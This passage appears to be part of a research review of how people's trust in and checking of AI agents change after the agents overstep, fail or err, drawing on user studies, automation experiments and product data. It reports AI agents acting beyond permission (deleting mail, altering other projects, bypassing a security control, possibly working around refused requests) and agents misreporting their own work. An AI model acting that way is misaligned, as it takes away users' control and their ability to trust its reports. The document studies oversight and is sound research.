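Users' willingness to delegate again is just as hard to translate into behaviour, because they may mean that they would check the agent's work more closely. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) compared trust ratings with choices in 392 trials. Participants could reject the AI's help, accept it and verify the result, or delegate completely. They reported high trust in 217 trials but delegated completely in only 45 of these, keeping some control in the rest. When trust was low, they delegated completely three times.

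### Objecting to one action and still using the agent

The students in the OpenClaw experiment objected to a particular action minutes after it happened, so their answers depended less on memory. Pochampally and colleagues chose five tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and whether the student could undo the result. All 20 students did the tasks in the same order and rated each one on five-point scales.

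| Task, in order | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

High stakes alone don't explain the reaction to the email. The researchers considered the assignment check the highest-stakes task, since an error could lead a student to submit the wrong version for a grade, yet it was the task where students least wanted to approve the agent's action. The agent only identified a file, which the student could check before submitting, whereas the email went straight to its recipient. Pochampally and colleagues suggest, but can't prove, that students reacted to the email because it was both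 irreversible and visible to someone else.

The researchers inferred students' delegation regret from written comments rather than asking them to rate it. In comments on the email, 18 of the 20 students wanted a preview. The researchers distinguish delegation regret from a loss of trust after bad output and from "automation surprise", in which a machine's actions confuse its operator.

The email ratings don't separate these reactions as clearly. The email task had the lowest success score of the five, so some students may have trusted the agent less because they were less satisfied with its work. Some of the regret was also about a step the task called for.

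The tasks came in a fixed order, and straight after the email the students used the same agent to compare internships. Their average trust was 3.95, the highest of the session, and their wish for approval fell to 2.50. Their objection seems to have been limited to the email rather than extending to the agent as a whole. However, the experiment required them to continue, and no comparison group skipped the email. The students also didn't get a second email to send, so nobody knows whether they would have withheld that task or just asked for a draft.

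When asked at the end about future use, none of the 20 students ruled out using the agent. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. They agreed strongly that they would use it with the right safeguards (4.45 out of 5) and would prefer to approve important actions (4.60). They were more divided on whether they would hesitate to connect their real accounts (3.85). When asked for improvements, 15 wanted better previews.

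Some of this caution predated the email. Before using OpenClaw, 15 of the 20 participants had listed security and unintended actions among their concerns. Of the 64 students screened for the study, only 6% preferred to delegate fully. The participants didn't answer the same questions about future use before and after the session, so the study can't show how much the unreviewed email changed their plans.

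### When practitioners look more closely

Software practitioners have had longer to form habits than these students, but there is little evidence on what they do after an overstep. Salerno and colleagues asked 18 interviewees about unexpected behaviour related to permissions and described incidents from three of them. They dropped a question on the subject from their survey after a trial run because the fixed answers felt too restrictive, so the 115 survey responses don't show how common such incidents are or how people respond.

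One of the three interviewees had refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. The agent then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee suspected that it had found a way around the refusals, but it might equally have found a permitted alternative, so the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had overstepped. Another had given an agent full permission and sometimes found extra files or an altered README, the file that introduces a project. The third was the practitioner whose agent had changed other projects in a shared workspace.

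Their other answers show no typical reaction. The person who had refused the requests was among the more careful interviewees, approving actions by hand and questioning deletions. The one who had found extra files often approved requests without much thought when rushed. The one whose projects had been altered had come to trust agents more as the tools matured. The interviews don't show whether any of these attitudes came before or after the incidents.

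Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 76.6% said they checked a request more carefully if it involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% did so if the request was unexpected. Fewer (30.8%) said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. More than half (56.1%) said they would never grant full administrator access, and 23.4% would never let an agent delete anything.

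The reasons that Salerno and colleagues report concern the current request and its setting, and a previous overstep isn't among them. That may be because they took the survey's answer options from the interviews, where few such incidents came up. People may also become suspicious of a kind of action, such as deletion, after an overstep and later describe only the suspicion.

Users scrutinize an agent less as they get used to it and its requests. Of the respondents, 33.6% had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Several interviewees also relaxed when the agent worked in an isolated environment.

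Some of the decline is due to time pressure, fatigue or too much information rather than confidence in the agent. In the survey, 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning for these reasons. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work would let the agent generate it, then test whether it ran and ship it without reading it.

People may also overstate how carefully they check. While 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% approved them by default. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a settled preference. A user who keeps approving requests after an overstep may have forgiven it, or may not be reading the requests.

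## What did earlier research find about trust after a machine fails?

Users' accounts of their agents depend on what they remember and choose to report. Older laboratory studies avoided this problem by making a machine fail at a known moment, then recording how much people trusted it and whether they kept using it.

### Operators in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Some of the earliest experiments used a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Operators could leave the work to the controllers or do it by hand, so their choices showed how much they relied on the automation. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four of these experiments.

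In the first study, some faults were brief and others continued, but both kinds affected trust over several trials. A rating taken right after a failure would therefore understate the damage, and trust didn't return to its old level as soon as the plant worked again.

The second experiment showed that operators' choice between automatic and manual control depended on both their trust in the controller and their self-confidence, meaning their confidence that they could run the plant by hand. Roughly, people leave a controller on when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Suppose an operator's trust falls from 8 to 6 out of 10. She will probably keep using the controller if she rates her own skill at 4, and take over if she rates it at 7.

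Lee's statistical model, which followed trust and self-confidence over time, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. Those figures include the effect of each operator's standing preference for manual or automatic control, so trust and self-confidence explained less by themselves. The model also worked in a third experiment with different faults.

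In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that operators were much more willing to leave automatic control than to turn to it. They switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made the plant hard to run by hand, very few switched to automatic control, and some kept manual control until the process failed catastrophically. If operators had weighed trust in the automation and self-confidence evenly, more of them should have switched back to automatic control when they had trouble with manual control.

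Besides taking over, operators could watch the machine more closely. In Lee's fourth experiment, they looked more often at automation they didn't trust. Muir and Moray found the same pattern in another process-control simulation, along with a strong correlation between trust and use. They also concluded that trust rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. That sequence is less certain than the other findings, because *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

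### Giving up a better forecaster

Taking over from a machine can be a mistake if the person is worse at the job. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and used application data to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants then saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some saw the results of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students.

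The model was more accurate in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90–97% larger in a second task about airline passenger numbers. Even so, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had watched the model do better. Among that 83%, the drop in use was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that could test it.

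Confidence followed a similar pattern. In the table, ratings run from 1 to 5, and each "seen" group saw only the forecaster in question.

| Study | Model, not seen | Model, seen | Human, not seen | Human, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: admissions, own forecasts | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| 3a: airline passengers, own forecasts | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| 3b: the same task, larger sample | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
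| 4: admissions, another person's forecasts | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people tolerate mistakes from humans more readily than from algorithms. The table supports this best when the human forecaster is the participant. In Study 4, where the human forecaster was a stranger, confidence in the model fell by 0.44 points and confidence in the stranger by 0.32, which is not a large difference.

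Losing confidence in the model was also reasonable. People in Study 3b who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank 30 of the 50 US states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Those who had seen its results still expected about 15. After seeing the model perform, participants were about equally confident in the model and in the human, but most made the mistake of betting on the human, whose forecasts were worse. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own.

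### Small adjustments

The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told 288 participants that a model predicting students' test scores was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When participants had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use the model. That share was 76% when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 points, and 73% when they could overrule half the forecasts.

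The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second study, 47% of participants chose a model they couldn't change, compared with 71% when they could adjust its output by up to 10 points, 71% at 5 points and 68% at 2 points. Even a 2-point adjustment, which could do little about an average error of 17.5 points, made people more willing to use the model. A user might likewise return to an agent because of a new control that would have done almost nothing to prevent the overstep.

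Participants were more willing to use forecasts they could adjust slightly, whether the forecasts came from another person or an algorithm. The share choosing them rose from 21% to 41% for the person's forecasts and from 46% to 69% for the algorithm's.

Participants in these studies had been told about the model's errors but hadn't experienced them. The exception was the third main study, in which 818 participants used the model, learned how far off the forecasts had been and then chose again. More than 80% in every group went on using the model in some form. But by then everyone had the option of an adjustable model, so we can't tell how many would have stopped using the model without that option. People who had been able to adjust the forecasts in the first round were more willing to accept them unchanged in the second (30%, compared with 12% of the others).

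### Is aversion the default?

People don't generally start out hostile to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and contrasts this with earlier evidence that people turn to human judgment after seeing an algorithm err. The two findings are compatible, since most participants in the 2015 studies also chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance.

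Recent reviews find that whether people prefer AI to humans depends heavily on the task. According to MIT Sloan, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personalization. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this resistance is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

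These results concern whether people prefer AI to a person, not how their reliance changes after a failure. Still, they suggest that someone who restricts an agent after it oversteps is probably reacting to what it did rather than acting on a general dislike of machines.

### Obvious mistakes and early mistakes

Across four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make a blatant mistake, defined as one that even people with little expertise confidently recognise (*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*). Blatant mistakes reduced reliance more than equally wrong answers that were harder to spot, both for a model making numerical estimates and for a language model solving reasoning problems.

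One explanation is that people take an error on an easy task as a sign that the machine will also fail on harder ones. This inference is fairly reliable when judging other people, since someone who can't add is unlikely to manage calculus. It's less reliable for software, which can be good at hard problems and bad at some easy ones.

Müller-Trede and colleagues directly replicated an influential study and found signs that blatant mistakes contribute to algorithm aversion. Participants avoided another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. This weakens the idea that people hold machines to a special standard, and some of what looks like prejudice against machines may be a reaction to the kind of error.

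The generative AI experiment described earlier found no significant difference between errors on easy and hard tasks. But a task's difficulty is only a rough guide to how obvious its errors are. If an assistant answers a difficult legal question by citing a court that doesn't exist, many people will see the mistake at once. Researchers who sort errors by task difficulty may miss an effect that depends on whether people recognise the errors.

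Mittal and colleagues' participants tended to rate the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. If people react most to what they can easily see, they may well react more strongly to a minor overstep than to a serious one. For example, a user would easily notice an unwanted file on the desktop, which does little harm, but might miss a change to who can read a shared folder, which could do much more.

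There is less evidence on whether an early failure does more lasting damage than a late one. In the mailbox owner's tally, an early overstep raises the estimated risk more at first, but the timing makes no lasting difference. After 300 tasks with one overstep, her estimate is 0.5% whether the overstep happened on the tenth task or the 290th. Guo and Yang's model of the drone experiment works the same way, and it closely matched most people's ratings.

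But the participants had to complete all 100 trials. Real users can quit, so an early failure may do lasting damage to trust through the hot-stove effect. A late failure can also deserve more weight than it gets in the tally if it comes just after an update, because the agent may have changed.

### Apologies and explanations

Researchers studying trust repair have tested, usually with robots, what a machine can communicate after it fails. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues had 30 participants work with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks and counted stock. In each task the robot succeeded once and then failed. After failing, it displayed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100, and the average rating started at 65.3.

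| When participants rated their trust | Delivering bricks | Counting stock |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

After the apology, participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Every participant received the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have recovered without it. In the delivery task, ratings of the robot's warmth and communication returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Even that smaller rise is hard to justify, because the robot had done nothing in the meantime to demonstrate competence.

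Explanations may work more slowly. For *When Robots Say No* (2025), Webb, Huang and colleagues built a game in which a robot helped the player put out fires. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help. It told 19 players only that it was busy, and told another 19 that it first had to help someone leave the building. It became available again after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for both groups.

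Trust fell sharply at first with or without the explanation. On a ten-point scale, it dropped from 8.11 to 4.26 without the explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, about 20 minutes long, the group without the explanation had regained about half of its lost trust, reaching 6.21, while the group with it had regained nearly all, reaching 7.89.

The benefit of the explanation is less clear in a longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, than in the quick ratings during play. On the questionnaire, trust fell by 6.35 points out of 100 without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size.

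### Competence and integrity

Trust researchers distinguish between doubts about a machine's competence, or whether it can do the job, and doubts about its integrity, or whether it will keep to people's goals and instructions. Either can make people lose trust in the machine. With robots, integrity describes how people judge the machine, so the term doesn't imply that it has motives.

Lapses of competence and breaches of integrity might need different repairs. Capable people sometimes fail, so one lapse is weak evidence of incompetence, and apologizing for it does little harm. One breach of integrity is much stronger evidence about character because honest people seldom cheat, and an apology confirms that the breach happened. In that case, a denial can protect trust better than an apology, as long as people believe it.

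Studies reviewed by Webb and colleagues fit parts of this account. Sebo and colleagues found that an apology could help after an error that people attributed to incompetence. Bai and Chen studied a robot that departed from a person's directions in a navigation task, which is closer to an overstep than most laboratory failures. Explanations blaming outside factors restored the most trust, and admissions of a failure of integrity restored the least.

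Trust is harder to repair after repeated violations. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations with a robot that kept violating trust. Webb and colleagues report that no strategy fully repaired trust in the robot's integrity or returned trust to its starting level. The violations may have come too close together for trust to recover between them. People also had good reason to discount an apology or a promise from a robot that then did the same thing again.

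An overstep can look like a failure of competence or of integrity. If the mailbox assistant deleted messages because it took "tidy up" to include deletion, its owner may see it as incompetent. If she had told it never to delete anything, the same deletion looks more like a breach of integrity. This may help explain why the users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control.

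Denying an overstep is a poor remedy, even if it would calm the user. The agent's actions often leave evidence, such as a log, a sent message or a missing file, and a user who finds it then has reason to distrust the agent for the denial as well as the overstep.

### When repaired trust is warranted

Most studies of trust repair count higher trust as success, whether or not the machine deserves it. The robot in Webb and colleagues' game deserved it, because it had a good reason to decline in both groups. The explanation corrected a misunderstanding, and players who didn't receive it trusted the robot too little. In Naderi and colleagues' experiment, the apology followed a real failure and didn't make the next task more likely to succeed.

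An apology is evidence that a fault is gone only if an assistant without the fault is more likely to apologise than one that still has it. If an assistant apologises whenever a user complains, its apology is not evidence either way. In the earlier example of a lasting fault, the mailbox owner estimated a 44% chance of another deletion the next time she asked the assistant to tidy up, and an apology of this kind leaves that estimate unchanged.

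Suppose the assistant's maker then releases an update, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that it has removed the fault. If it has, the risk returns to 1 in 300. Her new estimate is

0.2 × 44% + 0.8 × 0.33% ≈ 9%.

This is much better, but when the letters are worth $300, a check that catches half of all oversteps is still worth about $14 per task and costs $0.75. She should therefore keep checking until the assistant's work shows that the fault is gone.

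An explanation can be more useful than an apology because it may tell the user what to change. If the assistant reports that it understood "tidy up" to include deletion, she can rewrite the request or remove its permission to delete. Her lower estimate of the risk of another unwanted deletion is then based on a change she made herself, and she can test that change on a few messages she doesn't need.

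The explanation still has to be true, and the most reassuring one may not be. If blaming outside factors restores the most trust, as Bai and Chen's result suggests, a product designed to win back users could favour that explanation whatever caused the failure. Lia and Dipta found that agents also misreport their own work, so a log of what the agent did is better evidence than its own account.

### What carries over to agents

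The plant experiments are useful because operators who lost trust in the automation could run the plant by hand. An experienced programmer who loses trust in a coding agent can likewise write the code herself. Someone who can't program may keep using the agent after the same overstep because she trusts her own ability even less. Researchers studying agent users should therefore measure both trust in the agent and confidence in doing the work without it. Otherwise, they could conclude that users have forgiven an agent when they still depend on it.

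Users may also be reluctant to delegate to an AI agent again, as operators were to return to automation. If the mailbox owner takes back all her sorting after the deletion, she may keep sorting by hand even when she is slower and loses more mail than the assistant did. Similarly, people in the forecasting studies often stayed with their own predictions even though these were worse.

The main lesson of the algorithm aversion studies may not apply to agents that overstep. In those studies, rejecting the model was a mistake because only accuracy mattered and the model was more accurate. An agent that deletes mail without permission may be excellent at sorting it. Taking away its power to delete isn't algorithm aversion, because the user may trust its accuracy and still not want it to decide what to delete.

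Most of the machines in these experiments failed by doing an assigned job badly, and couldn't have overstepped in this way. The admissions model could misjudge students but had no power to admit them, and the plant's controllers each ran their own part of a single process. The robot that departed from a person's directions comes closer, but that person had only one route to protect, while an AI agent's user may have a mailbox, a bank account and a project folder.

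Users of agents also have more ways to respond than participants in the 2015 studies did. Dietvorst and colleagues made participants choose either the model or the human for the whole paid round, so anyone who had lost a little confidence in the model had to keep it or drop it. The mailbox owner can let the agent keep sorting, forbid it to delete anything and ask to see drafts. Laboratory rates of abandonment may therefore exaggerate how many users would drop an agent, and may not reflect the smaller restrictions they would choose instead.

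Failures in the laboratory also came closer together, within minutes of one another, while an agent might work without trouble for months between oversteps. Trust recovered over several trials in a pasteurisation plant, but those trials can't be converted into days or weeks of using an agent.

People expect a colleague who promises to ask before deleting anything to remember that promise, but an agent's promise may exist only as text in one conversation, where it can be lost as easily as a limit the user typed. Unless the promise becomes a saved instruction or a changed permission, the agent may start the next session with the same powers and no record of the promise.

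## How long does extra checking last?

If an agent starts its next session with the same powers, a user who wants to prevent another overstep has to keep checking its work. Experimental results conflict on how long people keep this up. In a simulated spacecraft, people who had seen an automated aid fail once were still checking it more thoroughly two hours later. With a coding agent, any extra care may have disappeared after the agent completed one task correctly. Both experiments studied reactions to faulty work rather than unauthorised actions, and ended within hours of the failure.

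### Why checking fades

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. People slip into it easily because even worthwhile checks rarely find anything. On the earlier figures, the mailbox owner should read roughly the next 100 of her assistant's plans after the deletion. Each plan has about a 1 in 300 chance of revealing an overstep, so she has a better than 70% chance of finding nothing in two and a half hours of reading.

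If a user skips checking an agent's plan, she will probably see no consequence. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes how this can become a feedback loop. When an aid gives good advice, people trust it more and check it less, and if nothing goes wrong, the lighter checking seems justified. A failure starts an opposite loop, which the researchers expected to be stronger.

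Users of AI describe something similar. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One examined the system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Some of this decline is reasonable, because checks that find no problems are evidence that the risk is low. The mailbox owner would be complacent if she stopped reading plans after the first ten, or if she kept skipping them after the assistant gained access to her bank account. Researchers therefore need to know the risk before they can call a decline in checking complacency.

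Checking also competes with other work for attention. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

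After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Constant reliability seems to have made people less watchful only when they had other things to do. Users of agents often do, since they delegate partly to free up time. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked in the background.

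Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice can't overcome it. The review also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Experiencing a failure does change how people check, but the change can be narrow.

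### What people learn from a failure

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, and for half of them it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

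In the test that followed, the aid missed two more faults. At the first miss, 80% of the students who had received only the warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced misses in training. At the second miss, the rates were nearly equal (22.2% and 18.2%), presumably because the warning-only group had learned from the first. The groups had only about a dozen students each, so the percentages are rough.

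Experiencing missed alarms didn't make the students check diagnoses more carefully. Both groups looked at about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and the rate was almost the same in both groups. The wrong diagnosis came at the very next fault after a missed alarm, so even a recent failure of one kind didn't stop most of them from being misled by another.

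Earlier, the laboratory had found the reverse pattern. Students who experienced false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Exposure to failures didn't eliminate errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in one such experiment still followed a wrong diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues regard this separation as desirable because it lets people trust one function of a system more than another. The separation works well if the functions fail for different reasons. After the deletion, the mailbox owner might start checking what her assistant deletes but not what it forwards. If the assistant deleted the letters because it interprets vague requests too broadly, the same fault could also lead it to forward something private.

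The effect of a failure can last for some time when a later failure is of the same kind. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students for hours, warned them to cross-check every diagnosis, and then gave them a similar aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

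The 20 correct diagnoses took two hours. During that time, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed for a complete check, while the others looked at 92.0%. The gap didn't narrow noticeably, although the first group's trust in the aid slowly recovered. A researcher who had measured only trust would have concluded that the effect was wearing off.

The early failure also seems to have helped students catch the final one. Only 2 of the 44 students who had experienced the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't. Both of those 2 students were in the group that had received 20 correct diagnoses. This could be an early sign that the effect was fading, but the numbers are too small to tell.

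People can look at everything they need to catch an error and still miss it. Of the 11 students who followed the final diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed, but 4 of those 5 couldn't correctly report what they had seen. In a separate experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had looked at all the necessary information. People who caught the error had slowed down when a reading didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it had spent no longer than usual. A record of which plans or file changes a user opened can therefore overstate how well the user checked them.

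### Hidden defects after a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues ran a similar test with a coding agent. After their interviews, they had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They also had to run a set of automatic checks, though the researchers had warned them that these covered only basic functions.

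In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one that failed visibly. Code with a silent defect passed the automatic checks. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could find this by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the total wasn't zero. A visible failure, such as code that returned an empty list, didn't pass the checks and came with a comment exposing the problem.

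Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They caught 38.9% of those that came before a visible failure in the round and 40% of those that came after, so seeing a failure first made almost no difference on average. But the rate seemed to depend on what happened between the visible failure and the silent defect.

| When the silent defect came | Defects caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
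| Before the round's visible failure | 14 of 36 | 38.9% |
| Straight after the visible failure | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| After the visible failure and one correct task | 1 of 11 | 9.1% |

Dissanayake and colleagues think that people may briefly become more careful after a visible failure, and that a single success may end the effect. They call the evidence suggestive, and there are good reasons to treat it with caution.

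The last two rows of the table come from only 12 and 6 participants, most of whom appear twice. Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small groups, gives a p-value of 0.023, so a difference at least this large would be unusual if timing had no effect. But the test assumes a different person did each task. The researchers therefore rely more on a permutation test, which reassigns whole participants to the two groups in every possible way and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed difference. Its p-value is 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

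The counts are also off by one. The last two rows add up to 13 defects caught out of 35, but the overall figure of 40% requires 14. Fisher's test gives exactly 0.023 if participants caught 13 of 24 defects straight after the failure, so the missing catch probably belongs there. If so, the contrast is slightly stronger than the table shows.

Differences between the tasks are a bigger problem. Only 1 of 12 participants noticed that the agent had merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, while 9 of 12 noticed the ignored refunds. A group that happened to get harder tasks would look less careful. The researchers allowed for this by comparing each result with the average for its task, and the difference between the groups remained (p = 0.020). But each average came from only 11 or 12 attempts, and only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups.

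Fading alone doesn't explain the pattern very well, either. If a visible failure made people more careful only for a while, the catch rate should have returned to about 39%, its level before the failure. Instead it fell to 9%. The rise from 39% to 50% straight after the failure could easily be chance, so most of the contrast comes from the very low rate in the smallest group. Perhaps a correct result after a failure reassures people so much that they check less than they did at first. But even if the 11 tasks in that group were independent, 1 catch in 11 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 41%.

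The comparison also doesn't fully separate tasks before a failure from tasks after one. Each participant had the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so half of the 36 silent defects in the "before" row came in the second round, after the participant had seen a visible failure in the first. If the effect of that failure lasted, it would have raised the "before" rate as well and hidden the difference.

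### Confident misses and better second rounds

Participants who missed a silent defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they caught the defect (4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second). A user who checks more closely only when unsure will therefore miss many defects.

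Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants caught the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that difference may be time spent fixing the defect. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also informative when each person's ratings were compared with each other. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it.

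Participants who missed a defect had usually done some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants went beyond the compulsory checks. But in 23 tasks their extra checks were only general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it, much like the students who opened the right spacecraft readings and failed to take them in.

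After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed. In the second round, they caught 18 of 35 silent defects (51.4%), up from 10 of 36 (27.8%) in the first. The share of tasks with some extra check stayed at about 92%. The clearest improvement was in recognising defects, which participants did in 54.3% of tasks, up from 30.6%.

Seeing the results may have caused this improvement. One participant had expected to do well on all three tasks, but after learning of a failure suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. However, everyone saw their results, so there is no comparison group, and practice with the software and this type of task could have produced some or all of the gain. Someone who has learned that an experiment contains traps may also be no more careful at work.

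If the results did help, it may be because they showed participants the kind of mistake that both they and the automatic checks were missing. In the visible failures, the checks caught the agent's mistake, which could even have encouraged people to rely on the checks. This explanation would fit the spacecraft experiments, in which people became more careful mainly about the kind of failure they had experienced.

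The same idea might explain why extra checking lasted so much longer in the spacecraft, where the early failure and the final one were both wrong diagnoses. The students had also spent hours learning which readings to compare, and could usually verify a diagnosis by opening two to four of them. The programmers had to work out for themselves what might be wrong with each new piece of code, which is much harder than repeating a known routine.

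How long extra checking lasts after an overstep may depend on what the user decides to check. The mailbox owner could keep up a specific routine for months, such as looking at the list of deletions before approving it. Deciding to be more careful with the assistant gives her nothing specific to do, and the coding experiment suggests that this kind of care is easily lost.

### Does experience sharpen monitoring or erode it?

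Product data cover much longer periods than these experiments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. In their first 50 sessions, they let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

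Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they learn. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, and Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "active monitoring". Users who stop approving routine actions could also have more attention for the few that matter.

Laboratory evidence partly supports this. In one of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, participants gradually stopped looking at readings that were merely useful, but kept looking at over 90% of those they needed to verify a diagnosis. They checked less because they had learned what to check. But 18 people in the same experiment followed a wrong diagnosis, so efficient checking didn't guarantee that they took in what they saw.

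The less favourable interpretation is that users are reviewing less of the agent's work and the extra interruptions don't make up for it. A person who approves every action can refuse an unwanted one without interrupting the agent. With auto-approve on, users can stop an action already under way only by interrupting the agent. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users object to fewer actions in total.

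The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same data, concluding that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but only by four percentage points, and about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without interruption. The figures don't measure whether anyone was watching during those turns.

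Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions may have been responses to oversteps, but the published categories don't show which. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely people watch the agent.

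Intervention rates also depend on how good the agent is. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because they had less to correct. A change in the rate is therefore a poor measure of vigilance unless researchers also know how many mistakes the agent made.

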